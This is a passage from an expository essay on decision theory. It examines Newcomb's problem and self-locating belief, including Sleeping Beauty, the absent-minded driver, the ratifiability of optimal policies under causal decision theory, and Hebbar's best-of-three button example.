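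Aaronson's "you-complete" argument was meant to show that any reliable predictor must be simulating you. A reader objected that the predictor only has to forecast which boxes you take, and that simulating a small part of your brain might be enough. Aaronson replied that you could base your choice on any memory or feeling you liked. But a predictor can be right 99% of the time without simulating those memories and feelings if fewer than one person in a hundred acts on them. The reader also pointed out that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor could check whether each person knew and accepted it. He would then no longer need a simulation, and people who accepted the solution would do better to take both boxes.

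The low threshold gives the defender another reply, because an agent can seldom be sure how the predictor works. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that he runs a simulation and a 99% chance that he uses a survey. Her credence in being the simulation is between about 0.5% and 1%, depending on how she divides credence between hypotheses with different numbers of instances of her. Both figures are well above the 1/1001 threshold, so she should one-box. But her reason has little to do with the predictor's reliability, since she would two-box if she could rule out a simulation, even if his record were just as good.

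Barnett defends one-boxing without appealing to the agent's uncertainty about who she is. He accepts that the prediction is fixed and that her act doesn't cause it, but he thinks its reliable connection with her choice should still count. From Lewis's replica argument he concludes that a theory should count predictions if and only if it counts simulations. A defender of the simulation argument has to reject this, because it matters a great deal to her whether the predictor ran a simulation or read a file.

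### Knowing that one is the original

An agent might instead insist that she knows she is not a simulation. She could reject functionalism and hold that a simulation of her would be a "zombie", which behaves as she does but has no experiences. Since she knows that she has experiences, she would know that she is not the zombie. Neal accepts this inference for anyone who holds this view, and thinks she should then treat the simulation like any other way of sorting people and take both boxes.

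*Perspective Based Reasoning Could Absolve CDT* argues, for a different reason, that she can't use probabilities here. It treats the first-person perspective as a basic part of reasoning. You know which person you are because you experience the world from that person's point of view, and you can't derive this from any physical description. According to the post, it makes no sense to ask for the probability that you are a particular member of a group of similar observers. There would then be no value of *s* to use in the simulation argument.

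Knowing that I am *this* person doesn't tell me whether this person is flesh and blood or part of a computation. Someone who wakes in an unfamiliar room can know who she is without knowing whether she is in Paris or Rome. If the probability that she is part of a computation is undefined, the agent is not entitled to set it at zero, as the usual argument for two-boxing requires.

The post avoids this difficulty by separating two versions of Newcomb's problem. In the first, someone else analyses the agent as a mechanism, and the post holds that she then makes no decision. In the second, she does decide, but she has to regard her own choice as unpredictable, and Omega, the predictor, has a good record only because of statistics. For example, he might always guess one-boxing in a population where 90% of people one-box. The post says that two-boxing is then completely rational. EDT also recommends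 two-boxing here, because Omega makes the same guess whatever the agent chooses. The example therefore removes the correlation that made CDT and EDT disagree.

### Should the agent identify with anything that matches her?

Carlsmith raises the problems of selfish agents and predictors without simulations under the heading "Identity crises are no defense of CDT", along with two others. One comes from the twin prisoner's dilemma, where the players may know which of them is which, for example because one wears a blue hat and the other a red one. The authorities might even have changed the copy's values, so that the original wants flourishing utopias and the copy wants paperclips. Carlsmith thinks the original should still cooperate if their choices are closely enough correlated and the benefits of cooperating are large enough. Uncertainty about her identity can't be the reason, because she knows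 which one she is.

The other problem is that this kind of uncertainty isn't what persuades Carlsmith to one-box. Carlsmith imagines practising with play money, choosing in ever more elaborate ways and finding the million every time after one-boxing and never after two-boxing. By the time real money is at stake, the choice seems to be simply between a million and a thousand, and how the predictor makes its predictions no longer seems to matter. This doesn't refute Neal, who distrusts intuitions about predictors whose methods nobody has described, but it suggests that many one-boxers have a different reason from the one the simulation argument offers.

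Cooper and colleagues suggest a way to extend the argument to predictors who don't simulate anyone. Perhaps whether an agent identifies with something should depend only on how that thing behaves or functions. If so, an agent who is certain that the prediction will match her choice should perhaps treat the prediction as an exact copy of herself and give some credence to being it. She would then have a causal reason to one-box even without a simulation.

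It is unclear whether the money gives the agent a reason to believe that she might be the prediction, or only a reason to wish that she believed it. If the prediction is a full simulation, she has a reason to believe it that doesn't depend on the money. If functionalism is true, the simulated agent has the same experiences as the original, so neither can tell which she is. This uncertainty would also affect her other beliefs. For instance, if she thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the original, she should think there is a 50% chance that her experience will end before she sees inside the box.

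A written prediction consisting of the words "one box" can match the agent's choice perfectly without having any experiences. If she gives equal credence to being that prediction and being the person choosing, she seems committed to a 50% credence that nobody is there to wonder. Aaronson's definition of "you" would count whatever produced the prediction as another copy of her, but a definition can't show that it has a point of view. Someone who thinks that functioning alike is what matters can also deny that she could be the written prediction, because two words on paper don't carry out her reasoning.

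Cooper and colleagues say they are looking for reasonable self-locating beliefs that bring CDT's recommendations into line with the ex ante optimal policy. This is a sensible way to find out which beliefs would have this effect, but the fact that a belief leads to the right recommendation is not evidence that it is true. A CDT agent facing the psychologist with his inkblots would still need some reason to think that she could be his prediction, even though believing it might make her better off, just as signing a contract to one-box before he made the prediction would have.

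## The absent-minded driver and how likely you are to be each instance

If Newcomb's predictor is certain to run one simulation, there are two instances of the agent, and it seems natural for her to give equal credence to being each one. Her credences are harder to determine if the number of instances depends on chance. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor who tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he simulates the agent and fills the opaque box only if the simulation one-boxes. If it lands heads, he runs no simulation and fills the box at random. A one-boxer therefore finds the money half the time after heads and every time after tails, or 75% of the time overall. A two-boxer finds it only 25% of the time, so the predictor is 75% accurate about both.

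Assume again that every instance wants the original to get as much money as possible. The agent might be at the real boxes after heads, at the real boxes after tails, or in the simulation after tails. All three positions feel the same to her. How she should divide her credence among them is a question with the same structure as the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about a woman who loses her memory.

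### Sleeping Beauty

Adam Elga presented the Sleeping Beauty problem to philosophers in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all this, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

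"Halfers" answer 1/2 and "thirders" answer 1/3. Applied to the predictor, their views give the agent these credences:

| Where the agent is | Halfing | Thirding |
|---|---|---|
| At the real boxes, after heads | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| At the real boxes, after tails | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| In the simulation, after tails | 1/4 | 1/3 |

A halfer keeps the prior probability of each world and divides it among the instances in that world. A thirder gives each position credence in proportion to the expected number of instances there. The expected number is one half in each of the three positions, so a thirder thinks there is a 1/3 chance that she is the simulation. A halfer thinks the chance is 1/4.

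Elga's argument for thirding has two steps. First, if the coin landed tails, Beauty has no reason to think it is Monday rather than Tuesday, so she should give those two possibilities equal credence. Second, if she learns that it is Monday, she should think heads and tails equally likely, because the researchers need the result only on Monday night and could wait until then to toss the coin. Monday with heads, Monday with tails and Tuesday with tails are therefore all equally likely.

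Lewis replied in 2001 that Beauty should stay at 1/2 when she wakes, because she already knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once and so learns nothing relevant to the toss. But Lewis also held that she should raise her credence in heads to 2/3 if she learns that it is Monday, even if nobody has tossed the coin yet. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, gives a rule for halfers that avoids this result. Beauty starts from her probabilities for the possible worlds, removes any world that her evidence rules out, and then divides the remaining probability among the positions she might occupy. Learning that it is Monday rules out neither heads nor tails, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2.

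The economists Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) defined both kinds of belief before Elga's paper appeared. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, they imagined someone facing the same problem repeatedly. Over 1,000 rounds, the predictor would produce about 1,500 instances of the agent, about 500 of them simulations. Thirding matches this share of instances, one third. Halfing starts from the share of rounds with each result and splits it among the instances in the round. Piccione and Rubinstein had no firm view about which was right, and philosophers still disagree. Ackermans (2024), in *Sleeping Beauty*, offers a new argument for thirding after what he describes as two decades of heated debate.

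Elga's argument doesn't refer to payoffs, so a CDT agent who accepts it has a reason for her credences apart from the good choices they lead to. But Briggs notes, as Elga himself did, that giving equal credence to indistinguishable positions has a strange consequence: someone who learns that the world contains many exact duplicates of her should become very confident that she is one of the duplicates. Brian Weatherson has also objected that an agent who has no idea where she is may not be entitled to any precise credence about it.

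### A prize on which halfers and thirders disagree

With a possible million in the opaque box, it makes no difference to CDT whether the agent is a halfer or a thirder, because 1/4 and 1/3 are both far above the 1/1001 threshold. Suppose instead that the opaque box holds either $2,500 or nothing, and the transparent box still holds $1,000. Assessed in advance, the two policies are worth:

One-boxing: 0.75 × $2,500 = $1,875

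Two-boxing: 0.25 × $2,500 + $1,000 = $1,625

One-boxing is the ex ante optimal policy by $250. Under CDT, the agent gains $2,500 for the original by one-boxing if she is the simulation, and loses $1,000 if she is at the real boxes. Her expected gain from one-boxing is

Thirding: 1/3 × $2,500 − 2/3 × $1,000 = about $167

Halfing: 1/4 × $2,500 − 3/4 × $1,000 = −$125

A CDT agent who thirds takes one box, and a CDT agent who halves takes both. More generally, one-boxing is the better policy when the prize is above $2,000, and a thirding CDT agent switches to one box at that same amount. A halfing CDT agent switches only above $3,000, so she chooses the worse policy for every prize between $2,000 and $3,000.

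Halfing goes wrong here because CDT counts only the effects of each instance's own act. Halfing splits the probability of tails between two instances, so the $2,500 gained in the simulation and the $1,000 lost at the real boxes each get half the weight they have in the advance calculation. After heads there is only one instance, so the $1,000 loss keeps its full weight. Thirding avoids this problem by giving every instance the same weight.

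An EDT agent doesn't have this problem with halfing. She treats her choice as settling what both instances do, so she adds up both effects and then multiplies by the probability of tails, which for a halfer is still 1/2. Her two totals are $1,875 and $1,625, the same as in the advance calculation. (If she thirded, she would count the tails world's effects once too often.)

Christopher Hitchcock (2004) used bets to make a similar case against halfing. On Sunday, a bookmaker offers Beauty a bet that pays her $15 if the coin lands tails and costs her $15 if it lands heads. Each time she wakes, he offers her a bet that pays $10 on heads and costs $10 on tails. He adds a few cents to each bet so that it slightly favors someone whose credence in heads is 1/2. If Beauty is a halfer and follows CDT, she accepts every bet and loses about $5 however the coin lands. On heads, she loses $15 and wins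 back $10, and on tails, she wins $15 and then loses $10 twice.

Hitchcock has the bookmaker sleep and wake on the same schedule as Beauty, so that he never knows more than she does. A bookmaker who knew the day could also take money from thirders, by offering the second bet only on Mondays. But as Briggs explains, he would have to deceive them, because a thirder who knew the plan could infer from the offer that it was Monday and would decline.

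A thirding CDT agent refuses Hitchcock's second bet because she values it at 1/3 × $10 − 2/3 × $10, a loss of about $3.33. A halfing EDT agent also refuses it, because she expects that if the coin landed tails, she will make the same bet on both days and lose $20. Briggs proves that, given some background assumptions, no set of bets of this kind can guarantee a loss to either agent. So if they want to avoid such losses, a causal decision theorist should follow the thirder's rule and an evidential decision theorist should follow the halfer's.

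Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* reaches a similar result for games in which the payoffs from separate decisions add up. In these games, thirders who follow CDT maximise their expected payout as assessed in advance, while halfers who follow CDT sometimes do not. These results show which credences a causal decision theorist should use in her calculations, but they are weaker evidence about the probability that the coin landed heads, because it would be odd if that probability depended on whether the person estimating it preferred CDT or EDT.

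### The driver's plan

In the examples so far, a coin toss determined how many instances there would be. In Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example, the number depends on the agent's own choices. A man in a bar is planning his drive home along a highway with two exits. The first leads to a disastrous area, for a payoff of 0. The second takes him home, for a payoff of 4. If he drives past both, he spends the night at a motel, for a payoff of 1. The exits look the same, and he knows that he won't remember whether he has already passed one.

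Suppose first that he can't randomise. If he plans to exit, he will exit at the first junction and get 0, so he plans to continue, which gets him to the motel and a payoff of 1. But when he comes to a junction, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either one, so exiting now seems to be worth 2, the average of 0 and 4. He wants to change his plan even though he has learned nothing unexpected and his preferences are the same. If he then reflects that he would have exited at the first junction too, he must conclude that he is still there, where it is better to continue.

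He can do better by leaving each decision to chance. Let *p* be the probability that he continues when he comes to a junction. He gets home if he continues once and then exits, and reaches the motel if he continues twice, so his expected payoff is

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

Tossing a coin at each junction gives him an expected payoff of 1.25. The slope of V is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3, where V reaches its maximum of 4/3. He gets these expected payoffs only if he randomises afresh at each junction. If he tossed one coin in the bar and followed the result all night, he would end up in the disastrous area or at the motel, but never at home.

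Randomising can help in more realistic cases for the same reason. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, give the example of a recommendation system that runs on many phones and can't coordinate them during the day. If every phone follows the same fixed rule, they all show the same content and the system learns little from users' responses. If each phone chooses at random, the system can try a range of content.

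### The driver's choice at a junction

A driver who has adopted the best policy always reaches the first junction and reaches the second on two-thirds of his trips. When he comes to a junction, thirding makes his credence in being at each one proportional to these frequencies, so he gives 3/5 to the first and 2/5 to the second.

Under CDT, he considers what would happen if he exited or continued at this junction only, and followed his policy at any later one. If he is at the first junction and continues, he will have a 1/3 chance of exiting at the second for a payoff of 4 and a 2/3 chance of getting 1 by continuing again, which averages 2. The values are therefore:

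Exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6

Continue: 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

Neither action is better, so the driver has no reason to depart from his policy. A policy is ratifiable if, according to CDT, the agent gains nothing by deviating from it at one point while following it everywhere else. Continuing with probability 2/3 is ratifiable for a driver who reasons as a thirder.

When the driver expects to continue with probability 2/3, continuing and exiting are equally good, so CDT doesn't give him a positive reason to continue with exactly that probability. But 2/3 is the only ratifiable probability, because CDT gives him a reason to move away from any other. If he expected to continue with probability 1/2, continuing would be worth 2 and exiting 1.33, so he would want to continue more often. If he expected to continue with probability 0.8, exiting would be worth 1.78 and continuing 1.33, so he would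 want to exit more often.

Piccione and Rubinstein observe that the best policy is no longer ratifiable with halfing. Under that policy, one trip in three ends at the first junction, and the driver splits the probability of the other two trips equally between the first and second junctions. He therefore gives 2/3 to being at the first junction and 1/3 to being at the second. Continuing has an expected value of 1.67 and exiting 1.33, so he wants to continue more often than the best policy allows. He settles on continuing with a probability of about 0.74, which has an expected value in advance of 1.316, compared with 1.333 for the best policy.

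Thirding also raises the driver's expected payoff from 4/3 in the bar to 1.6 at a junction, although he was certain that he would reach one. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern pointed out that he would think 4/3 a fair price for the trip while in the bar, then refuse to accept that price at the first junction. The 4/3 is an average over trips, while the 1.6 is an average over junctions, which counts the better trips twice. On trips where he exits at the first junction he gets 0 and faces one decision, while on the others he gets 2 on average and faces two. Refusing the 4/3 does him no harm, since the trips he goes on to make are worth 4/3 on average, but the 1.6 is not a forecast of his average payoff per trip.

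### One junction or the rest of the trip?

The driver's indifference depends on his treating this junction as the only one he controls. Suppose instead that he thinks he can choose a new probability for this junction and any later one. With credence 3/5 in being at the first, he would prefer to continue with probability 1/3 instead of 2/3. The only policy he would never want to revise in this way is to continue with probability 4/9. Its expected payoff in advance is about 1.19, less than that of tossing a fair coin at each junction.

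Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry argued in 1997 that the driver determines his action only at the junction where he is, and that he can coordinate his actions at both junctions only in the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein replied to them and other critics in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997). They asked why a driver who changes his mind should treat the change as a one-off, when he will soon be in exactly the same situation and reason the same way. An evidential decision theorist would ask a causal decision theorist the same question about twins.

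If the driver could set a device that took over for the rest of the trip, he would control later junctions, but he would also have an option that he did not have in the original problem. Suppose the device makes him continue with probability 1/3 from then on. If he sets it a quarter of the time and otherwise continues with probability 2/3, his expected payoff before the trip rises from 1.333 to 1.375. Wanting to use the device would then suggest that his old policy was no longer the best one. Without a device, a resolution that he makes at the first junction and forgets before the second does not control what he does at the second.

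Piccione and Rubinstein also raised a deeper worry about the driver's credences. In standard decision theory, the agent assigns probabilities to states of the world that don't depend on what she does. But whether the driver is now at the second junction depends on what he did at the first, and he gives that possibility a probability of 2/5 only because he expects to follow a certain policy. They suggested that one solution would be to stop maximising expected utility in such cases. Ratifiability instead keeps expected utility and requires the policy and the credences to fit each other. In their original paper, they found both ways of reasoning at a junction appealing and thought neither was right in every case.

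### Why the best policy is always ratifiable

CDT's agreement with the best policy in the driver's case is an instance of a general theorem. Suppose that everything that depends on an agent's policy does so only through exact copies of her, and that each copy draws its action from that policy independently. Then every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable for CDT with thirding.

The driver's problem shows how the proof works. Suppose he continues with probability *p* and considers raising it slightly. At the first junction, continuing leads to 4 − 3p on average and exiting leads to 0, so continuing gains 4 − 3p. At the second, continuing gives 1 and exiting gives 4, so continuing loses 3, but he gets there only with probability *p*. Adding the two effects, each weighted by how often he reaches the junction, gives

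(4 − 3p) − 3p = 4 − 6p

This is the slope of V. He can add effects that he worked out one junction at a time, even though changing his policy changes what he does at both, because a small change rarely makes a difference at both junctions on the same trip. If he raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.51, the effect at the first junction adds 0.025 to his expected payoff and the effect at the second subtracts 0.015, for a total increase of 0.01. The true increase is 0.0097. The 0.0003 difference comes from trips on which the change makes a difference at both junctions. It is proportional to the square of the change, so it doesn't affect the slope.

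CDT with thirding adds the same two effects but weights them by credence. The driver expects to face 1 + p junctions, so his credences are 1/(1 + p) for the first and p/(1 + p) for the second. His gain from continuing rather than exiting at this junction is therefore

(4 − 6p)/(1 + p)

In general, the causal gain from deviating once is the slope of the policy's value in the direction of the deviation, divided by the expected number of instances. That number is positive, so the gain and the slope have the same sign. If deviating from a policy at one point had a positive gain under CDT, shifting the whole policy slightly towards that action would raise its value as calculated in advance, so the policy could not have been the best one.

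The same formula accounts for the results of the earlier problems with simulations and twins:

| Problem | Slope of the policy's value | Expected number of instances | Causal gain with thirding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twins who both want A's payoff to be high | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Newcomb's problem with a certain simulation | $999,000 | 2 | $499,500 |
| The 75% predictor with a $2,500 prize | $250 | 1.5 | $167 |
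| The driver at p = 2/3 | 0 | 5/3 | 0 |

In the first three rows, the slope is how much better it is to cooperate or one-box with certainty than to do the opposite with certainty. It is still positive at the best policy, where the probability is already 1 and can't go higher. A best policy that randomises, such as the driver's, must be at a point where the slope is zero.

The theorem requires the option of randomising. A driver who could only choose between always exiting and always continuing would have no ratifiable policy, because each plan makes the other action look better when he reaches a junction. The theorem also requires the copies to randomise independently, and Cooper and colleagues show that this assumption can't simply be dropped. The requirement of exact copies is stricter than it may appear, since many predictors and twins resemble an agent without being exact copies of her.

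### Who proved what

Piccione and Rubinstein proved the theorem in 1997, but did not present it as a result about CDT. They treated the driver as a series of selves, each of which decides at one junction and takes the others' behavior as given, and showed that no self has a reason to deviate from an optimal strategy. They proved this by moving a small amount of probability from one action to another and comparing the slopes, as above.

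Briggs's *Putting a Value on Beauty* (2010) connects the choice between halfing and thirding with the choice between EDT and CDT. Its argument covers bets that an agent may accept or refuse, so it bears on her credences more directly than Piccione and Rubinstein's theorem does, but it doesn't characterise the ratifiable policies of every problem with copies.

Jessica Taylor gave a version of the theorem in 2016 for environments she called memoryless Cartesian environments. In these, an agent repeatedly observes something and acts, but remembers none of its earlier observations, so its policy can depend only on the current one. For example, it can follow one rule when it sees an empty box and another when it sees a full one. These environments include the driver's problem and, if the predictor runs a copy of the agent, Newcomb's problem with either opaque or transparent boxes. Taylor proved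 that the best policy in such an environment always agrees with CDT and thirding, and noted that a policy can agree with them without being the best.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) identified exactly which policies are ratifiable. As Cooper and colleagues state the result, a policy is ratifiable for CDT with thirding if and only if value doesn't slope upward from it towards any action. The earlier theorem follows, because value can't slope upward from the best policy in any direction open to the agent.

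### Ratifiable does not mean optimal

Every best policy is ratifiable, but a ratifiable policy may not be the best, because a large change could improve it even when no small change would. This problem does not arise for the driver, whose value curve has a single peak and no other ratifiable point.

Tewolde and colleagues extend the slope condition to problems in which the agent can tell some of her situations apart and may choose a separate rule for each. They show that the ratifiable policies are exactly the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points of the policy's value. In optimisation, this is the standard term for points that pass this kind of slope test when choices are constrained. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) proves that a ratifiable policy always exists, even in games with several forgetful players.

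Finding the best policy can be much harder than finding a ratifiable one. An agent can look for a ratifiable policy by starting with any policy and repeatedly making small changes that raise its expected value. But Tewolde and colleagues prove that deciding whether any policy reaches a given value is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently as the problems grow. The problem is NP-hard even when the agent never makes more than three decisions in a row and can't tell any of her situations apart. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) shows that allowing a small margin of error doesn't remove the difficulty.

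A CDT agent who thirds can therefore check whether a proposed policy gives her any reason to deviate, and the best policy will always pass this check. If several policies pass, she has to compare their values in advance to choose between them.

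## The best-of-three button

A CDT agent can settle on a bad ratifiable policy and find nothing wrong with it when judging one act at a time. *Operationalizing FDT*, which Vivek Hebbar posted in March 2026, gives an example. Someone simulates a deterministic agent three times in identical circumstances. Each time, the agent can press a green button or do nothing. Each press costs $1, and the agent receives $1,000 if at least two instances press. Assume all the money goes into one account and every instance wants to maximize the balance.

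| Instances that press | Total |
|---|---|
| None | $0 |
| One | −$1 |
| Two | $998 |
| Three | $997 |

Identical deterministic instances all do the same thing, so the total will be either $0 or $997. An EDT agent compares these amounts and presses. Hebbar argues that a CDT agent won't press, even if it thinks it could be any of the three instances, because it can't see its own press as the deciding vote.

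### Why it doesn't help to be any of the three

If the agent expects the other two instances not to press, it expects pressing to lower the total from $0 to −$1, whichever instance it is. Its expected gain from pressing is therefore −$1, whatever its credences about which instance it is. Unlike Newcomb's problem with a simulation, this case has no position in which the agent's act raises the total regardless of what the others do.

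If the other two press, they secure the $1,000 without the agent, so a third press lowers the total from $998 to $997. The agent knows that the other two will match each other, so either both press or neither does, and pressing loses $1 in both cases. Hebbar is therefore right about this case, and CDT recommends against pressing even if the agent isn't pessimistic about the others.

Pressing the button makes money only if exactly one of the other two agents presses, in which case it raises the total from −$1 to $998. A commenter on the post said that CDT recommends pressing unless the agent is more than 99% sure that the other two will do the same thing. The exact threshold is 99.9%, because pressing costs $1 and wins $1,000 whenever the others split. But a deterministic agent that knows the other two are its exact copies can rule out a split.

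### What changes if the agent can randomise

Another commenter replied that CDT can ratify the best policy if the agent can randomise, citing the theorem about exact copies. Let *p* be the probability that each instance presses, independently of the others. At least two press with probability 3p² − 2p³, and the expected cost of the presses is 3p, so the policy's value is

V(p) = 1000(3p² − 2p³) − 3p

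One instance's press makes the difference when exactly one of the other two presses, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Under CDT, the expected gain from pressing is therefore

2000p(1 − p) − 1

This is one third of the slope of V, as the theorem implies for three instances. It is zero at two values of *p*, which the table shows alongside the two deterministic policies.

| Probability of pressing | Value of the policy | CDT gain from pressing | Ratifiable? |
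|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | −$1 | Yes |
| About 0.0005 | −$0.00075 | $0 | Yes |
| About 0.9995 | $997.00075 | $0 | Yes |
| 1 | $997 | −$1 | No |

The best policy is ratifiable, but so are never pressing and the worst policy, which is to press about once in 2,000 times. Always pressing is not ratifiable because one of the three presses is unnecessary. The best policy occasionally skips a press, which makes it better than always pressing by less than a tenth of a cent.

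The commenter added that the randomisation has to be "sufficiently precise and 100% free". At p = 0.9995, pressing and not pressing are equally good, so if using a random device cost anything, the agent would do better to just choose one of them. Always pressing isn't ratifiable, so the only ratifiable policy left would be never to press. The same is true if the device offers only whole percentages, because an agent that expects to press 99% of the time gains about $19 by pressing, while one that expects to press every time gains $1 by not pressing.

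A third commenter doubted that the best policy was ratifiable and tested it with a prize of $5. The best probability of pressing is then about 0.887, for an expected total of about $2.16. According to the commenter's sums, an instance that never pressed would raise this to $2.262 if the other two kept to the policy. Someone else found the mistake. If the instance doesn't press, it gets $3 when both of the others press and loses $1 when only one does, so the expected total is

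0.887² × $3 − 2 × 0.887 × 0.113 × $1 = about $2.16

This is the same as before, so the instance gains nothing by deviating. The first commenter then apologised for what was probably a typing error.

Randomising helps only if the instances do it independently. If one coin toss decided for all three, their choices would match and CDT would again recommend against pressing. Cooper and colleagues describe a different problem in which CDT also fails without independent randomisation. A predictor simulates an agent, then puts $3 in whichever of two boxes the simulation did not take, or in one at random if it took neither. The agent can then pay $1 to take one box. If it can't randomise independently of its simulation, any box it takes will be empty, so its best policy is to take neither. But whatever it believes about the simulation's choice, it must think at least one box has a 50% or greater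 chance of holding the $3. A CDT agent that gives any credence to being the real one therefore prefers to pay for a box.

### Moving one instance and moving all three

For an agent that never presses, the slope of V is −3. If the value kept falling at that rate, always pressing would be worth −$3, but it is worth $997. *Imperfect-Recall Games* points out that CDT's valuation of a deviation is a first-order approximation of this kind, and that it can give unreasonable values for policies far from the current one.

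The approximation fails because the value of a press depends on how many other instances press. Compared with no presses, one press loses $1, but two gain $998. Whichever instance the agent thinks it might be, it considers changing only its own act, so it never considers the effect of adding two presses together. This didn't matter for the twins who both wanted A's payoff to be high, because the separate effects of their acts added up to the effect of both cooperating.

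The loss from never pressing has no upper limit. If the prize were $1 million, never pressing would still be ratifiable and still be worth nothing.

### Which ratifiable policy will the agent adopt?

*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* separates two ways of judging a plan. A plan is "rationally choosable" if it would be rational to pick it from a list of all possible plans. It is "rationally implementable" if, at each choice, one could rationally do what the plan requires. For a deterministic CDT agent facing the button, always pressing is choosable but not implementable, and the reverse is true of never pressing. For an agent that can randomise, pressing with probability 0.9995 is both choosable and implementable. But never pressing remains implementable, so an agent that checks only its individual choices can still end up never pressing.

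The policy the agent ends up with depends on its initial estimate of how likely each instance is to press. Suppose it keeps adjusting that estimate in the direction CDT recommends. If the estimate starts above 0.0005, pressing has a positive expected gain, and the estimate rises to 0.9995. If it starts lower, it falls to zero. An agent whose initial estimate is drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1 would settle on never pressing only about once in 2,000 times.

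The commenter who defended the best policy thought that not pressing was ratifiable "more robustly". This is true in that an agent that expects no presses strictly loses by pressing, whereas an agent following the best policy is indifferent. But the first agent would press if its estimate of how likely the others are to press rose from zero to one in a thousand.

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* tested computer searches that improve a policy in small steps. The researchers generated 61 problems and ran each search from 12 random starting points. In the main results, the searches found the best policy in every case where a slower method had established that policy's value. But the researchers also constructed a problem in which all the searches ended at a ratifiable policy that could be arbitrarily worse than the best one.

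### The impossible penalty

In Hebbar's second version, the agent still gets $1,000 if at least two instances press, but loses $1 only if exactly one does. Three identical deterministic instances could never incur this penalty. Hebbar says a CDT agent will nevertheless decide not to press, because it fears this logically impossible penalty.

| What the other two do | CDT gain from pressing |
|---|---|
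| Neither presses | −$1 |
| Exactly one presses | $1,001 |
| Both press | $0 |

If the agent is certain that the other two will press, a third press has no downside and doesn't change the result. Always pressing is therefore ratifiable, but only weakly, because the agent has no reason to prefer pressing to not pressing. Never pressing is ratifiable too. CDT alone doesn't imply that the agent will refuse to press, as Hebbar claims. Whether it refuses depends on what it expects when it starts deliberating.

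Suppose the agent doesn't yet know what it will do, but knows that the other two will match each other. If it gives credence *q* to both pressing and 1 − *q* to neither pressing, its expected gain from pressing is −(1 − *q*). This is negative unless *q* is 1, so CDT recommends against pressing if the agent has any doubt that the other two will press. Hebbar's conclusion holds for any deterministic agent that starts with such a doubt, as an undecided agent presumably would.

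Doubts about each instance separately have the opposite effect. If each of the others presses independently with probability *p*, the expected gain from pressing is

(1 − p)(2003p − 1)

This is positive for every *p* between 1/2003 and 1. If the agent thinks each of the others has an independent 1% chance of failing to press, it expects to gain about $20 by pressing. If it instead thinks there is a 1% chance that both will fail together and a 99% chance that both will press, it expects to lose one cent by pressing.

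Hebbar finds it totally unreasonable for an impossible penalty to deter the agent, but concedes that functional decision theory also considers impossible cases. If the agent's program never presses, three presses are as impossible as one, yet the post's account of logical causation still has the agent ask what would follow if its algorithm pressed. Hebbar thinks this use of an impossible case is more reasonable, but calls that a subjective opinion.

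### Is this an ordinary coordination problem?

A causal decision theorist can answer that people face problems like this all the time. Three friends in separate rooms might share a bank account and face the same buttons and payoffs. If one of them is convinced that the others won't press, she would waste a dollar by pressing. They would do better if they all expected each other to press, but any mistake she makes is in what she expects of her friends, not in how she evaluates her act. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* explains that game theorists can treat a team with a common goal and limited communication as a single player who forgets things, which gives the comparison some formal support.

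On this view, CDT evaluates an act given the agent's expectations but doesn't settle where those expectations should come from. The agent could work out in advance which policy is best and expect its copies to do the same. If all three instances reason this way, each is right about the others. They would also be right if they all expected nobody to press, so accuracy alone doesn't favor the better policy. But an agent that has compared the policies has no obvious reason to expect the worse one.

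This answer works when the agent can randomise, and it works for the impossible penalty if the agent becomes certain that its copies will press. It doesn't work for the original deterministic case, in which each press costs $1, because an agent that expects the other two to press has a causal reason not to. Three friends could solve this problem and earn $998 by agreeing beforehand that one of them wouldn't press. Identical instances can't divide the roles, because whatever leads one of them not to press leads the others not to press as well.

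For that case, the causal decision theorist has to rely on the argument that CDT makes the best of the situation, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call an influential defence of two-boxing. Each instance does save $1 by not pressing, given what the other two do, but opponents will object to holding the others' choices fixed, as they did with the twins.

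## Twins who are similar but not identical

Human twins are never exact copies, so the theorem about exact copies doesn't cover them. Cooper and colleagues ask whether self-locating beliefs can still make CDT's recommendations match the best policy when another party's choice is only partly correlated with the agent's. In their main example, the twins who robbed a bank are Dorothea and Theodora. Dorothea chooses once whether to cooperate, by refusing to testify, or to defect. Theodora takes a drug that stops her from forming memories, wakes twice, and faces the same decision each time. She counts as defecting if she defects either time. Dorothea gets 3 if Theodora cooperates both times, plus 2 if Dorothea defects.

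Let *p* be the probability that Dorothea cooperates. She expects Theodora to cooperate each time she wakes, independently, with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

A dependence function gives another party's probability of acting in some way for each policy the agent might adopt. Here, *F*(*p*) is the probability that Theodora cooperates if her twin Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*. If Theodora were an exact copy of Dorothea, *F*(*p*) would equal *p*. But she is more indecisive than her sister. She cooperates with probability 1/6 if Dorothea always defects, 1/2 if Dorothea tosses a fair coin, and 5/6 if Dorothea always cooperates.

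Dorothea gets the 3 only if Theodora cooperates twice, so the value of her policy in advance is

V(p) = 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)²

Always defecting and always cooperating are each worth 25/12, or about 2.08. The best policy is to cooperate with probability 0.88, which is worth about 2.19.

### A majority vote of three simulations

Imagine drawing three actions independently from Dorothea's policy. The probability that at least two of them are "cooperate" is 3p² − 2p³, as it was for the best-of-three button. The dependence function is a simple transformation of this:

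F(p) = 1/6 + (2/3)(3p² − 2p³)

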